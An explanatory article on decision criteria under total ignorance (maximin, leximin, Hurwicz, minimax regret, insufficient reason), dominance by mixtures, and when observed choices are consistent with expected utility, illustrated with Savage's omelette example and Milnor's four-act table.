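# Inferring a decision criterion from choices made under total ignorance, and whether expected utility fits them

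## What is total ignorance, and which criteria have been proposed for it?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or should choose, when the result of a choice depends on facts they do not know. Most decision theorists assume that the agent can assign probabilities to those facts. In the mid-twentieth century, statisticians and economists developed a smaller branch that does without probabilities. In this branch, a *criterion* is a rule that selects or ranks the available options from their possible results alone. Several criteria have had serious defenders, and they often favour different options. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore try to infer the criterion behind them, and can check whether the same choices also fit an agent who has probabilities and maximises the average value of the result.

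### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists represent a choice as a table. Each row is an *act*, an option the agent can take. Each column is a *state*, a way the world might be. Each cell holds the *outcome* of that row's act in that column's state. The states must exclude one another and cover every possibility that matters, so exactly one is true, but the agent does not know which. The acts available in a choice are its *menu*.

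The textbook *Games and Decisions* by Luce and Raiffa (1957) uses an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg sits unbroken beside it. The cook can do one of three things with the sixth egg.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (1) | No omelette, five eggs ruined (0) |
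| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (0.95) | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (0.75) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (0.70) | Five-egg omelette (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are invented utilities, which the next part explains. What matters first is how much the cook knows about the egg.

Luce and Raiffa imagine a scientifically minded farmer who knows that, when five eggs out of six are good, the sixth is rotten with probability 0.008. The farmer faces *risk* because every state has a known probability. If the cook is instead a shopper who has read that between 1 and 10 percent of the eggs at this market are rotten, the shopper faces *ambiguity*, with bounds on the probability but no single figure. Isaac Levi, introducing Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), says an agent faces ambiguity when they cannot narrow the candidate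 probability assignments down to one.

*Total ignorance* is the extreme case, in which the agent knows the possible states and outcomes but has no information on how likely any state is. The textbook's example is a city boy who has never handled eggs. The five eggs in the bowl had white shells, but the sixth is speckled brown and seems to him an unusual size. He knows only that it is either good or rotten.

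Authors use different terms for total ignorance. Luce and Raiffa call it "complete ignorance" and class it under decision making under uncertainty. Bullock and Logan (1969), in *A Model for Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, also use "uncertainty" where the probabilities are unknown. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, finds the label "uncertainty" unfortunate, since an agent who knows the odds of a lottery is also uncertain how it will end.

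Real cases of total ignorance are probably rare. Luce and Raiffa report a common criticism of the whole literature, that people usually have some vague information about the true state. Even the city boy might reason that shops selling rotten eggs do not last long. Total ignorance is best treated as a limiting case, which is useful because only the outcomes can influence the choice.

### Utility, expected utility and the sure-thing principle

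A *utility* is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. If utilities are *ordinal*, only their order is meaningful. For example, the cook prefers a six-egg omelette with a dirty saucer to a five-egg omelette with a dirty saucer, and utilities of 10 and 2 would represent that preference as well as 0.95 and 0.75. If utilities are *cardinal*, the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful too, and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

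The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utilities from choices. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. A utility of 0.75 for the five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash therefore means that the cook is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 75 percent chance of the perfect omelette and a 25 percent chance of none. The method uses lotteries with known odds, so an agent can have cardinal utilities and still know nothing about the states of the problem it faces. However, finding those utilities requires asking about or observing other choices that involve known odds.

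A *prior* is a single assignment of probabilities to the states. Given a prior *p*, the *expected utility* of an act *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s),$$

where *u(a,s)* is the utility of the outcome of *a* in state *s*. For the farmer, the bowl has expected utility 0.992 × 1 + 0.008 × 0 = 0.992, the saucer about 0.948 and throwing the egg away about 0.701, so the egg goes into the bowl. The bowl keeps its lead over the saucer as long as the chance of a rotten egg stays below 6.25 percent. The shopper's range, 1 to 10 percent, runs across that line: the formula favours the bowl at one end and the saucer at the other. For the city boy there is no range to try.

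Behind the formula stands a condition that Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, then the preference between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is. Expected utility satisfies it because the shared terms cancel:

$$EU(a) - EU(b) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,[u(a,s) - u(b,s)],$$

and every state in which *a* and *b* agree contributes zero. Suppose a power cut might ruin dinner whatever the cook does with the sixth egg. The power cut is then a third column with the same entry in every row, and the cook can ignore it when weighing bowl against saucer.

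Savage made this principle one of several postulates and proved that an agent whose preferences obey them all behaves as if it had a prior and maximised expected utility. The probabilities can be the agent's own degrees of belief, without any record of frequencies to support them. Someone who accepts all the postulates needs no special theory of ignorance, since even the city boy will act on some probability. Ellsberg replied that reasonable agents often refuse to commit themselves to definite probabilities. All but one of the criteria that follow are for agents who refuse, and the exception supplies the missing probabilities by rule.

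### The criteria

Under *maximin*, the agent chooses the act whose worst outcome is best, which is the act that maximises min*ₛ* *u(a,s)*. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it in the 1940s for statistical decisions, where an investigator must choose a procedure for drawing conclusions from data. Statisticians tend to count losses instead of utilities, so the rule often appears as "minimax". The city boy who follows it breaks the egg into the saucer, because that act's worst-case utility, 0.75, is the highest of the three.

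Luce and Raiffa think the popular defence of maximin, which treats nature as a hostile opponent, is often misleading. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a cautious strategy makes sense partly because the opponent has reason to play the strategy that hurts most; nature has no such reason. The remaining argument for maximin is that it is cautious, but this caution can mean giving up a large possible gain for a slightly better worst case. Between an act with utilities (0, 100) in two states and another with (1, 1), maximin selects the second, and would still select it if the 1s shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. Allowing randomisation can also change what maximin selects. The acts (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have a worst case of 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected utility of ½ in each state. The calculations below leave out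 randomisation.

Under *maximax*, the agent compares only the best outcome of each act and chooses the act whose best outcome is highest. Few people recommend it, and it serves mostly to mark the optimistic extreme.

*Leximin* fixes a weakness of maximin, which can't choose between acts with the same worst outcome. If the power cut has utility 0 in every row, all three acts tie under maximin, even though, by the sure-thing principle, the cook should ignore that column. When the worst outcomes tie, leximin compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until one act is better. The saucer wins again because its second-worst outcome has utility 0.75, against 0.70 and 0 for the other acts. Gustafsson traces the rule to the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 book on social welfare.

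The *Hurwicz criterion* ranks acts by a weighted mixture of their extremes,

$$H(a) = h \cdot \max_s u(a,s) + (1-h) \cdot \min_s u(a,s),$$

where *h*, between 0 and 1, measures optimism. At *h* = 0 it is maximin and at *h* = 1 maximax. (Many texts, the 1957 one included, attach the symbol α to the worst outcome, so that *h* = 1 − α.) The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced it in February 1951 in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, a research body in economics. As the essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts, he had in mind cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. Luce and Raiffa give a less solemn account, in which Hurwicz was himself a maximin man and added the index to appease people who found maximin too gloomy. They also suggest a way for an agent to find its own *h*: compare an act with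 utilities (0, 1) to a sure *x*, and adjust *x* until neither seems better. The *x* at that point is *h*.

*Minimax regret* looks at what the agent will have missed. The regret of an act in a state is its shortfall from the best act on the menu in that state,

$$r(a,s) = \max_{b} u(b,s) - u(a,s),$$

and the agent takes the act whose largest regret is smallest. Savage proposed it in 1951 as an improvement on maximin; Sinn (1980) credits Niehans with the idea as well, in 1948. In the example of (0, 100) against (1, 1), the first act can fall short by at most 1 and the second by 99, so the agent takes the first and the complaint against maximin disappears. The argument for working with shortfalls runs like this. Promise the agent a ten-dollar bonus if some particular state turns out to be true, whatever the agent does. The bonus gives no reason to switch acts, and regrets leave it out, whereas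 worst cases may shift because of it.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret. For example, a drop from 5 to 3 need not cause the same regret as a drop from 11 to 9. Regret also depends on which other acts are available, which matters when choices are used as evidence. Savage himself later lost his enthusiasm, and in a later preface to *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices.

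The *principle of insufficient reason* is the exception mentioned above. An agent with no ground for thinking one state likelier than another treats all *n* of them as equally likely and maximises expected utility, which here is the average of the row. The principle is much older than the other criteria. Luce and Raiffa credit Jacob Bernoulli, who died in 1705, while Gustafsson cites Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1774 memoir on inferring the causes of events. The rule is usually named after Laplace. A well-known problem is that the answer depends on how the agent lists the states. If the city boy lists two states, "good" and "rotten", the egg is rotten with probability ½. If he splits "rotten" into "rotten from age" and "rotten from a cracked shell", the probability becomes ⅔, though he has learned nothing. Defenders answer that the agent must choose the list carefully, so that the states seem on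 a par, but they must then explain what "on a par" means for someone who knows nothing.

These criteria require different kinds of utility. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* notes that maximin and maximax require only ordinal utilities. Leximin does too, because all three merely compare one outcome with another. Insufficient reason requires cardinal utilities because it averages them. So do the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted sum, and minimax regret, which subtracts one utility from another.

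### Milnor's four acts

*Games Against Nature* (1951), by the mathematician John Milnor, studied criteria for choice under total ignorance axiomatically. A table attributed to him, with four acts and four states, shows how far these criteria can diverge. No act does at least as well as another in every state, so dominance, the simplest way to discard an act, removes none of them.

| Act | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Worst | Best | Average | Hurwicz index |
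|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 2h |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4h |
| a₄ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3h |

The principle of insufficient reason selects a₁, which averages 1.25, while each of the other acts averages 1. Maximin and leximin select a₂, the only act that never yields 0. Maximax selects a₃. The Hurwicz criterion also selects a₃ when 4*h* > 1, that is, when *h* > ¼. It selects a₂ when *h* < ¼, and the two acts tie when *h* = ¼.

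For minimax regret, we first find the best entry in each column: 2, 4, 1 and 1. Subtracting each entry from the best in its column gives the regrets.

| Act | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a₂ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a₃ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes a₄, which is within 1 of the best act in all four states, though it is the best in none. This choice depends on which other acts are available. If a₃ is removed, the best entry in the second column drops from 4 to 3, so the largest regret of a₁ drops to 1 and a₁ ties with a₄.

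The table also shows which criteria depend on the utility scale. If we replace every number with its square root, the order of the outcomes stays the same, and maximin, leximin and maximax lead to the same acts as before. Insufficient reason now leads to a₂, since the average of a₁ has fallen to about 0.96 while that of a₂ is still 1. The Hurwicz agent takes a₃ only if *h* is above ½. Under minimax regret, a₁, a₂ and a₄ tie, each with a largest regret of 1. An observer who knows only how the agent orders the outcomes therefore cannot predict its choice under these last three criteria.

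The criteria can disagree in this way even when the payoffs look less contrived than Milnor's. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives the example of an investor choosing among company stocks in three economic scenarios. Removing one dominated stock leaves four. The stock that maximin ranks first, with payoffs of 37, 25 and 23, comes last under maximax, insufficient reason, minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion with *h* = ½. Maximin ranks it first because its worst payoff is 23, one unit more than the runner-up's.

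The calculations above derive an act from a criterion. An observer who knows only the table and the act may not be able to tell which criterion the agent used. If the agent took a₃, maximax would explain it, but so would the Hurwicz criterion with any *h* above ¼, or expected utility with a prior that made the second state more likely than not. In the kitchen example, the city boy who reaches for the saucer could be following maximin, minimax regret or insufficient reason, since all three recommend that act.

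## How far does dominance get, compared with expected utility?

Sometimes an agent can reject an act without settling on a criterion. Suppose the cook considers a fourth act, pouring the five good eggs down the sink and going hungry, which has utility 0 whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the saucer has utility 0.95 if it is good and 0.75 if it is rotten. The saucer is better in both states, so the cook can reject the fourth act however cautious he is and whatever he believes about the egg.

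### Kinds of dominance

Act *a* *strictly dominates* act *b* if *u(a,s)* > *u(b,s)* in every state *s*. It *weakly dominates* *b* if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The saucer strictly dominates the sink. The bowl only weakly dominates the sink, because a rotten sixth egg ruins the omelette and the cook goes hungry with either act.

An act may also lose to a *mixture*, which is a random choice between other acts at fixed odds. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, use a small example with two states. Act *x* has utilities (1, 0), act *y* has (0, 1), and act *m* has 0.4 in both states. Neither *x* nor *y* dominates *m*, since each drops to 0 in one state. But the coin toss between *x* and *y* that came up under maximin is worth 0.5 in each state, which beats 0.4. In general, a mixture that picks each act *b* with probability λ*ᵦ* strictly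 dominates *a* if

$$\sum_b \lambda_b\,u(b,s) > u(a,s)\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

and weakly dominates it if the left side is never smaller and is larger in at least one state. Hillas and Samet (2020), in *Dominance rationality*, accordingly count four types of dominance: strict or weak, by a single act or by a mixture. To check for dominance by a single act, an observer needs only the agent's ordering of the outcomes. To check mixtures the observer needs cardinal utilities, since the value of a mixture is an average.

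All of this assumes that the act doesn't affect which state occurs. *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a set of study notes, makes this a condition for using dominance. To see why, suppose the cook has an egg left over and wonders where to keep it until tomorrow.

| Act | The egg is good tomorrow | The egg is rotten tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it on the counter | 1 | 0.1 |
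| Walk to the fridge | 0.9 | 0 |

The counter appears to strictly dominate the fridge because the columns wrongly treat the egg's fate as independent of where the cook puts it. The counter saves a walk worth 0.1 in either column, but in a hot kitchen the egg may rot on the counter and keep in the fridge, and then the comparison is 0.1 against 0.9. The cook should use states that his act can't change: the egg keeps anywhere, it keeps only in the cold, or it spoils anywhere. The counter then gives (1, 0.1, 0.1) and the fridge (0.9, 0.9, 0), so neither dominates. An agent who calculated expected utility with a single prior on the original columns would make the same mistake.

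### How many pairs of acts dominance ranks

Suppose the utilities of two acts, *a* and *b*, in each of *n* states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. In any one state, *a* has the higher utility with probability ½, so it has the higher utility in all *n* states with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The same is true of *b*, so one act dominates the other with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. This probability is ½ for two states, ⅛ for four and 1/512 for ten.

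A longer menu doesn't help much. With a hundred such acts and ten states, each act has 99 rivals, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of dominating it, so on average fewer than ten of the hundred acts are eliminated. Real payoffs are seldom independent. If two stalls sell the same eggs at different prices, buying from the cheaper one dominates, however many states the shopper can think of. But when acts differ in kind, dominance usually eliminates only a minority of them.

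An agent with a prior has no such gaps, because it can compare any two acts by their expected utilities. But the ranking depends on the prior. Because a prior may put its whole weight on a single state, *a* has higher expected utility than *b* under every prior exactly when *a* strictly dominates *b*. If *a* is better in one state and *b* in another, *a* has higher expected utility under some priors and *b* under others. So for pairs of acts, expected utility without a prior ranks no more than dominance does.

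### Which acts some prior supports

Larger menus are less simple, as *m* shows. An agent who thinks the first state has probability *p* values *x* at *p*, *y* at 1 − *p* and *m* at 0.4. The better of *x* and *y* is always worth at least 0.5, so *m* is never the best choice, although no single act dominates it. The mixture of *x* and *y* is what rules it out, and this holds generally. With finitely many acts and states,

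*an act maximises expected utility under at least one prior if and only if no mixture strictly dominates it.*

Wald proved theorems of this type for statistical procedures in the 1940s. In 1984, the economist David Pearce proved what game theorists call Pearce's lemma, a version for strategies in games. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, names both as models for a similar theorem about games played in stages.

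One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a mixture is better than *a* in every state. Then under any prior, the mixture has higher expected utility than *a*. Its expected utility is an average over the acts in it, so at least one of those acts must also have higher expected utility than *a*, which means *a* is not optimal.

The other direction is easiest to see in a picture, with *m* raised from 0.4 to 0.7. Each act is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its utility in the first state and whose vertical coordinate is its utility in the second. The points for *x* and *y* are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their mixtures fill the line segment between them, and *m*, at (0.7, 0.7), lies above that segment. No mixture is better than *m* in both states, so a straight line through *m* can separate the mixtures from the region above and to the right of *m*. The slope of that line gives a prior under which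 *m* is optimal. Here any *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 works.

Pearce's own proof used the theory of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Imagine that the agent picks a mixture σ to replace *a*, while an opponent picks the prior. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

$$\max_{\sigma}\min_{s}\,[u(\sigma,s)-u(a,s)] \;=\; \min_{p}\max_{b}\,[EU_p(b)-EU_p(a)].$$

The left side is positive when some mixture beats *a* in every state. The right side is positive when, under every prior, some other act has higher expected utility than *a*. Since the two sides are equal, each condition holds exactly when the other does.

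By the theorem, an observer who knows the agent's utilities can refute expected utility from a single choice only if some mixture strictly dominates that choice, making it incompatible with every prior. Agents who follow the criteria for ignorance do make such choices. If the options are *x*, *y* and the original *m*, and the agent cannot randomise, a maximin agent takes *m* because 0.4 is the best worst case. A minimax-regret agent also takes *m*, since it falls short of the best act by at most 0.6, while *x* and *y* can each fall short by 1. No expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would choose *m*.

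Weak dominance requires more care, because a prior can assign probability zero to the states in which an act does badly. If a mixture does at least as well as *a* in every state and better in state *s*, then it has higher expected utility than *a* under any prior that gives *s* positive probability. So *a* can be optimal only if the agent gives *s* probability zero, and even then *a* only ties with the acts in the mixture. Conversely, if no mixture weakly dominates *a*, then *a* is optimal under some prior with *full support*, meaning one that gives every state positive probability. Cheng and Börgers also prove this, along with a result about acts that are uniquely best.

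| How the mixtures of other acts compare with *a* | When *a* maximises expected utility |
|---|---|
| One strictly dominates *a* | Never |
| One weakly dominates *a*, none strictly | Only if the prior gives some state probability zero, and only in a tie |
| One equals *a* in every state, none dominates | Under some full-support prior, but only in a tie |
| None dominates or equals *a* | Under some full-support prior, as the unique best act |

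Statisticians call a procedure "admissible" if nothing weakly dominates it and "Bayesian" if it is optimal under some prior. They had long known that admissible procedures are Bayesian, but Cheng and Börgers found no mention in the statistical literature that the prior can have full support.

### Milnor's table again

Milnor's four acts were *a₁* = (2, 2, 0, 1), *a₂* = (1, 1, 1, 1), *a₃* = (0, 4, 0, 0) and *a₄* = (1, 3, 0, 0). No single act dominates another. But an agent who tosses a fair coin between *a₁* and *a₃* can expect

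$$\tfrac12 (2,2,0,1) + \tfrac12 (0,4,0,0) = (1,\,3,\,0,\,0.5),$$

which equals *a₄* in the first three states and beats it in the fourth. The mixture weakly dominates *a₄*, the act that minimax regret picked out.

A prior can still support *a₄* only if it gives the fourth state probability zero. In the remaining states *a₄* is halfway between *a₁* and *a₃*, so it can be optimal only if those two tie, which requires 2*p₁* + 2*p₂* = 4*p₂*, or *p₁* = *p₂*. The act *a₄* must also do at least as well as the sure 1 from *a₂*, so *p₁* and *p₂* must each be at least ¼. Under the prior (½, ½, 0, 0), for example, *a₁*, *a₃* and *a₄* all have expected utility 2, so an agent might pick *a₄* but has no reason to prefer it to *a₁* or *a₃*.

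Each of the other three acts is uniquely best under some prior: *a₁* under equal probabilities, *a₂* under a prior concentrated on the third state, and *a₃* under one concentrated on the second. No prior is consistent with a strict preference for *a₄*.

An observer who only sees the agent take *a₄* can't tell a strict preference from a tie. Adding 0.1 to every entry of *a₁* and *a₃*, and leaving the other acts unchanged, separates the two. A minimax-regret agent still takes *a₄*, whose largest regret is now 1.1, against 2 for both *a₁* and *a₃*. But the mixture now yields (1.1, 3.1, 0.1, 0.6) and strictly dominates *a₄*, so an expected-utility maximiser has to switch away from *a₄*, whatever its prior.

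### When only the ordering of outcomes is known

The argument against *a₄* depends on the utility numbers. With the square roots used earlier, *a₄* becomes about (1, 1.73, 0, 0), and no mixture dominates it. Under a prior of ⅓ on the first state and ⅔ on the second, it is worth about 1.49, ahead of *a₁* at 1.41, *a₃* at 1.33 and *a₂* at 1. The argument against *m* also depends on the numbers. With the value 0.4, *m* was not the best choice under any prior, but with 0.7 it was a reasonable one. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so someone who knows only that *m*'s outcome is in the middle can't rule *m* out.

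Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, found the condition that fits this situation. An act *a* is dominated in Börgers's sense if, for every non-empty set of states, some single act weakly dominates *a* on that set. The dominating act can differ from set to set. An act is undominated in this sense exactly when it is optimal for some prior and some utility function with the right ordering.

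Suppose the numbers in *a* = (1, 1), *b* = (2, 1) and *c* = (0, 2) show only the rank of each outcome. Then *a* cannot maximize expected utility, although *b* only weakly dominates it and *c* does not dominate it at all. Choosing *b* with high probability and *c* otherwise gives a higher expected utility than *a* in each state. In the first state, a small enough chance of *c* loses less than *b* gains over *a*. In the second, *b* equals *a* and *c* is better. Such a chance exists whatever the utilities are, though how small it must be depends on them. If *c* is not on the menu, *a* can maximize expected utility, because an agent certain of the second state would be indifferent between *a* and *b*.

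Strict dominance by a single act therefore implies Börgers's condition, which in turn implies weak dominance by a single act. Guarino suggests that experimenters could use the condition to test whether subjects' choices fit expected utility without assuming anything about their attitudes to risk. Such a test rules out fewer choices than one with known utilities, because both the prior and the utilities can be varied to fit the choices. Milnor's *a₄* passes this test easily.

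### Criteria that ignore the middle outcomes

If there are finitely many states, every criterion introduced so far respects strict dominance by a single act, but some fail to respect weak dominance. For example, (0, 1, 1) weakly dominates (0, 0, 1), but both have a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 1, so maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz criterion at every value of *h* rank them equal. Minimax regret also ranks them equal if (5, 0, 0) is on the menu, because each then has a maximum regret of 5, which occurs in the first state.

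The equality follows from ideas about ignorance that are attractive on their own. One is *symmetry*, the idea that relabelling the states should not matter. Another is *merging*, the idea that treating two states as one should not matter if every act on the menu has the same outcome in both.

An ignorant agent is indifferent between (0, 1) and (1, 0) by symmetry. If the second state is split in two, the agent is also indifferent between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) by merging. The agent is indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) by symmetry again, since they differ only by a swap of the first and third states. If indifference is transitive, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) must be equally good.

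Nehama (2017), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, proves the general version, in which preferences that satisfy symmetry, merging and a mild form of dominance depend only on the worst and best outcomes. The dominance condition has to allow ties, so it requires only that an act which does at least as well as another everywhere must not rank lower. The weak dominance listed among Hurwicz's conditions in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* must have the same meaning, because Hurwicz's rule ranks any two acts with the same worst and best outcomes equally.

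One response is to refine the criterion so that it breaks ties. Nehama lets a maximin agent break ties by the best outcome, but (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) tie on that as well. Leximin does separate them, since their second-worst outcomes are 1 and 0. The agent must cross off only one copy of the worst outcome at a time, because, as the study notes on *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* point out, a version that removes every copy can still violate dominance. However, leximin violates merging. Between (0, 2) and (3, 0), a leximin agent chooses (3, 0). If the second state is split in two, the options become (0, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 0), and the agent chooses (0, 2, 2). Nehama regards this kind of reversal as disqualifying, on the ground that nothing the agent cares about has changed.

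Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, give up the last step of the derivation instead. In their theory, indifference need not be transitive. The extreme outcomes still settle most comparisons, but the events in which an act does well or badly can have a secondary influence when the extremes are nearly equal. An agent can therefore prefer (0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1) while being indifferent between each of them and (1, 0, 0). They also show that no assignment of personal probabilities is compatible with such criteria. The obvious worry is that an agent who accepts any swap between acts it is indifferent between could trade (0, 1, 1) for (1, 0, 0), then trade that for (0, 0, 1), and end up with an act it considers worse than the one it started with.

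Expected utility has a version of the same problem. An agent who gives the second state probability zero is indifferent between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). As *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty* explains, conditional on an event with probability zero, all acts look the same. Requiring the agent to give every state positive probability would fix this, but the paper finds that too restrictive for game theory, where a player may be certain of what another player will do. It instead gives the agent a ranked list of priors. The agent compares acts by expected utility under the first prior, and turns to the next only to break a tie. This drops the assumption that a large enough gain in one respect can always make up for a loss in another. In *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) suspect that economists adopt this assumption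 more for mathematical convenience than for realism.

In Milnor's table, a first prior of (½, ½, 0, 0) leaves *a₁*, *a₃* and *a₄* tied. If the second prior gives the fourth state probability 1, the agent takes *a₁*, which yields 1 there while the other two yield 0. As long as every state has positive probability in some prior on the list, *a₄* can't be ranked first. A ranked list of priors thus restores weak dominance without requiring the first prior to give every state positive probability, but it doesn't help an agent who has no prior to put first.

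### The dispute over undominated acts

Take *x* = (1, 0) and *y* = (0, 1) again, with no information about the two states. Neither dominates the other. A follower of maximin or of insufficient reason calls them equally good. The economist Klaus Nehring instead holds that complete ignorance leaves undominated acts *incomparable*, meaning that the agent neither prefers one nor regards them as equal.

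A slight improvement to one act can distinguish incomparability from indifference. If *x* improves to (1.1, 0.1), an agent who was indifferent must now prefer it to *y*, because it strictly dominates the old *x*. An agent who found the acts incomparable may still have no preference, because the improved *x* is still worse than *y* in the second state. Experimenters have looked for this pattern in people.

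An agent with no preference between two acts may still have to choose one. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) handles this by giving the agent two rankings. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. In the model, the agent has a set of priors. One act is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, and subjectively at least as good if its *lowest* expected utility is at least as high. Under total ignorance the set contains all priors, so the objective ranking reduces to dominance, which compares acts state by state, and the subjective ranking reduces to maximin. On this account, an agent can have Nehring's incomparability and still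 make a definite choice. Maximin follows from the paper's axioms, though, and someone drawn to minimax regret will not feel bound by it.

The econometrician Charles Manski is more permissive. Manski (2022) writes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that when no act dominates all the others, a decision maker who doesn't know the true state can't maximise welfare and "can at most use some reasonable criterion". Expected utility with a subjective prior is one candidate among several. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the case of a patient at risk of an illness. Aggressive treatment prevents it better, but surveillance avoids the side effects, so the right choice depends on magnitudes that doctors may not know. He objects to "incredible certitude", the habit of deriving exact predictions from assumptions that nobody can support.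 A precise prior adopted in total ignorance seems open to the same objection.

Bayesians reply that a rational agent must have a prior. Savage's proof of this assumes that the agent can rank every pair of acts, which Nehring denies. The theorem on mixtures shows that the agent behaves as if it had some prior unless a mixture strictly dominates the chosen act. This is a weak reason for the agent to accept a prior, because an observer fits the prior to the choice afterwards, many others would fit equally well, and nothing so far requires the next choice to fit the same one.

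The Bayesian does better with a series of choices. Suppose a bookmaker offers the agent *x* or a sure 0.4 on Monday, then *y* or a sure 0.4 on Tuesday, about the same two states. The agent takes the sure 0.4 both times. Each choice is undominated. Monday's choice fits any prior that gives the first state at most 0.4, and Tuesday's choice fits any prior that gives the second state at most 0.4, but no prior fits both, since the two probabilities must add up to 1. If the payoffs also add up, the agent ends with 0.8 in either state, whereas taking *x* and then *y* would have yielded 1 in either state.

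A defender of incomparability can answer that dominance covers this case too, provided that the agent applies it to whole plans. An agent who sees both offers on Monday can reject the plan of playing safe twice without using a prior, because another plan strictly dominates it. But if Tuesday's offer comes as a surprise, dominance does not rule out playing safe again. The agent already has 0.4 from Monday, so the choice is between totals of (0.8, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.4), and neither dominates the other. An agent who had used the same prior on both days would not have played safe twice. A prior therefore protects against combinations of offers that the agent did not foresee, and the two sides disagree about whether that protection justifies committing to a probability for which the agent has no evidence.

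## Which choices tell the criteria apart?

An observer can find out which criterion an agent follows by changing a problem in a way that matters under only some criteria and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. Suppose a trader on an unfamiliar island has no idea how often it rains there. Tomorrow will be either dry or wet, and the trader must decide tonight whether to sell ice cream or newspapers. Ice cream has utility 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so *f* = (10, 0). Newspapers sell equally well in any weather, so *g* = (4, 4). The observer knows these utilities.

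### Three changes to a problem

Milnor described criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Maximin, maximax, the Hurwicz criterion, minimax regret and insufficient reason all satisfy five of those axioms, so testing these five won't help the observer tell the criteria apart. Each criterion ranks all the acts on a menu without cycles, and ranks a strictly dominated act below the act that dominates it. Relabeling the acts or states doesn't change the ranking (*symmetry*). Arbitrarily small changes in payoffs can't reverse a strict preference (*continuity*), and neither can changing the unit or zero point of the whole utility scale (*linearity*).

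Three further axioms do separate the criteria. *Column duplication*, the merging idea from the discussion of weak dominance, requires the choice to stay the same when a state is repeated. For example, the observer can split "wet" into "wet, with an even number of boats in the harbour" and "wet, with an odd number". The number of boats affects neither payoff, so the table just gains a copy of its second column.

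Under *column linearity*, adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state should not change the choice. For example, if the harbour master gives every trader a gift worth 20 on wet days, whatever they sell, the choice should stay the same. The ten-dollar bonus in the argument for minimax regret was a change of this kind.

*Row adjunction*, which most authors now call independence of irrelevant alternatives, applies when a new act is added to the available ones. The new act may be the best, but adding it must not reverse the ranking of ice cream and newspapers.

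| Criterion | Repeat a state | Add a constant in one state | Enlarge the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | Ranking can change | Stays | Stays |
| Maximin, maximax, Hurwicz | Stays | Ranking can change | Stays |
| Leximin | Ranking can change | Ranking can change | Stays |
| Minimax regret | Stays | Stays | Ranking can change |
| Expected utility with a fixed prior | Stays | Stays | Stays |

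An agent with a fixed prior passes all three tests because it divides the probability of a wet day between the two halves of that state. But it fails symmetry because the names of the states matter. If it gives a dry day probability ½, each half of "wet" gets about ¼.

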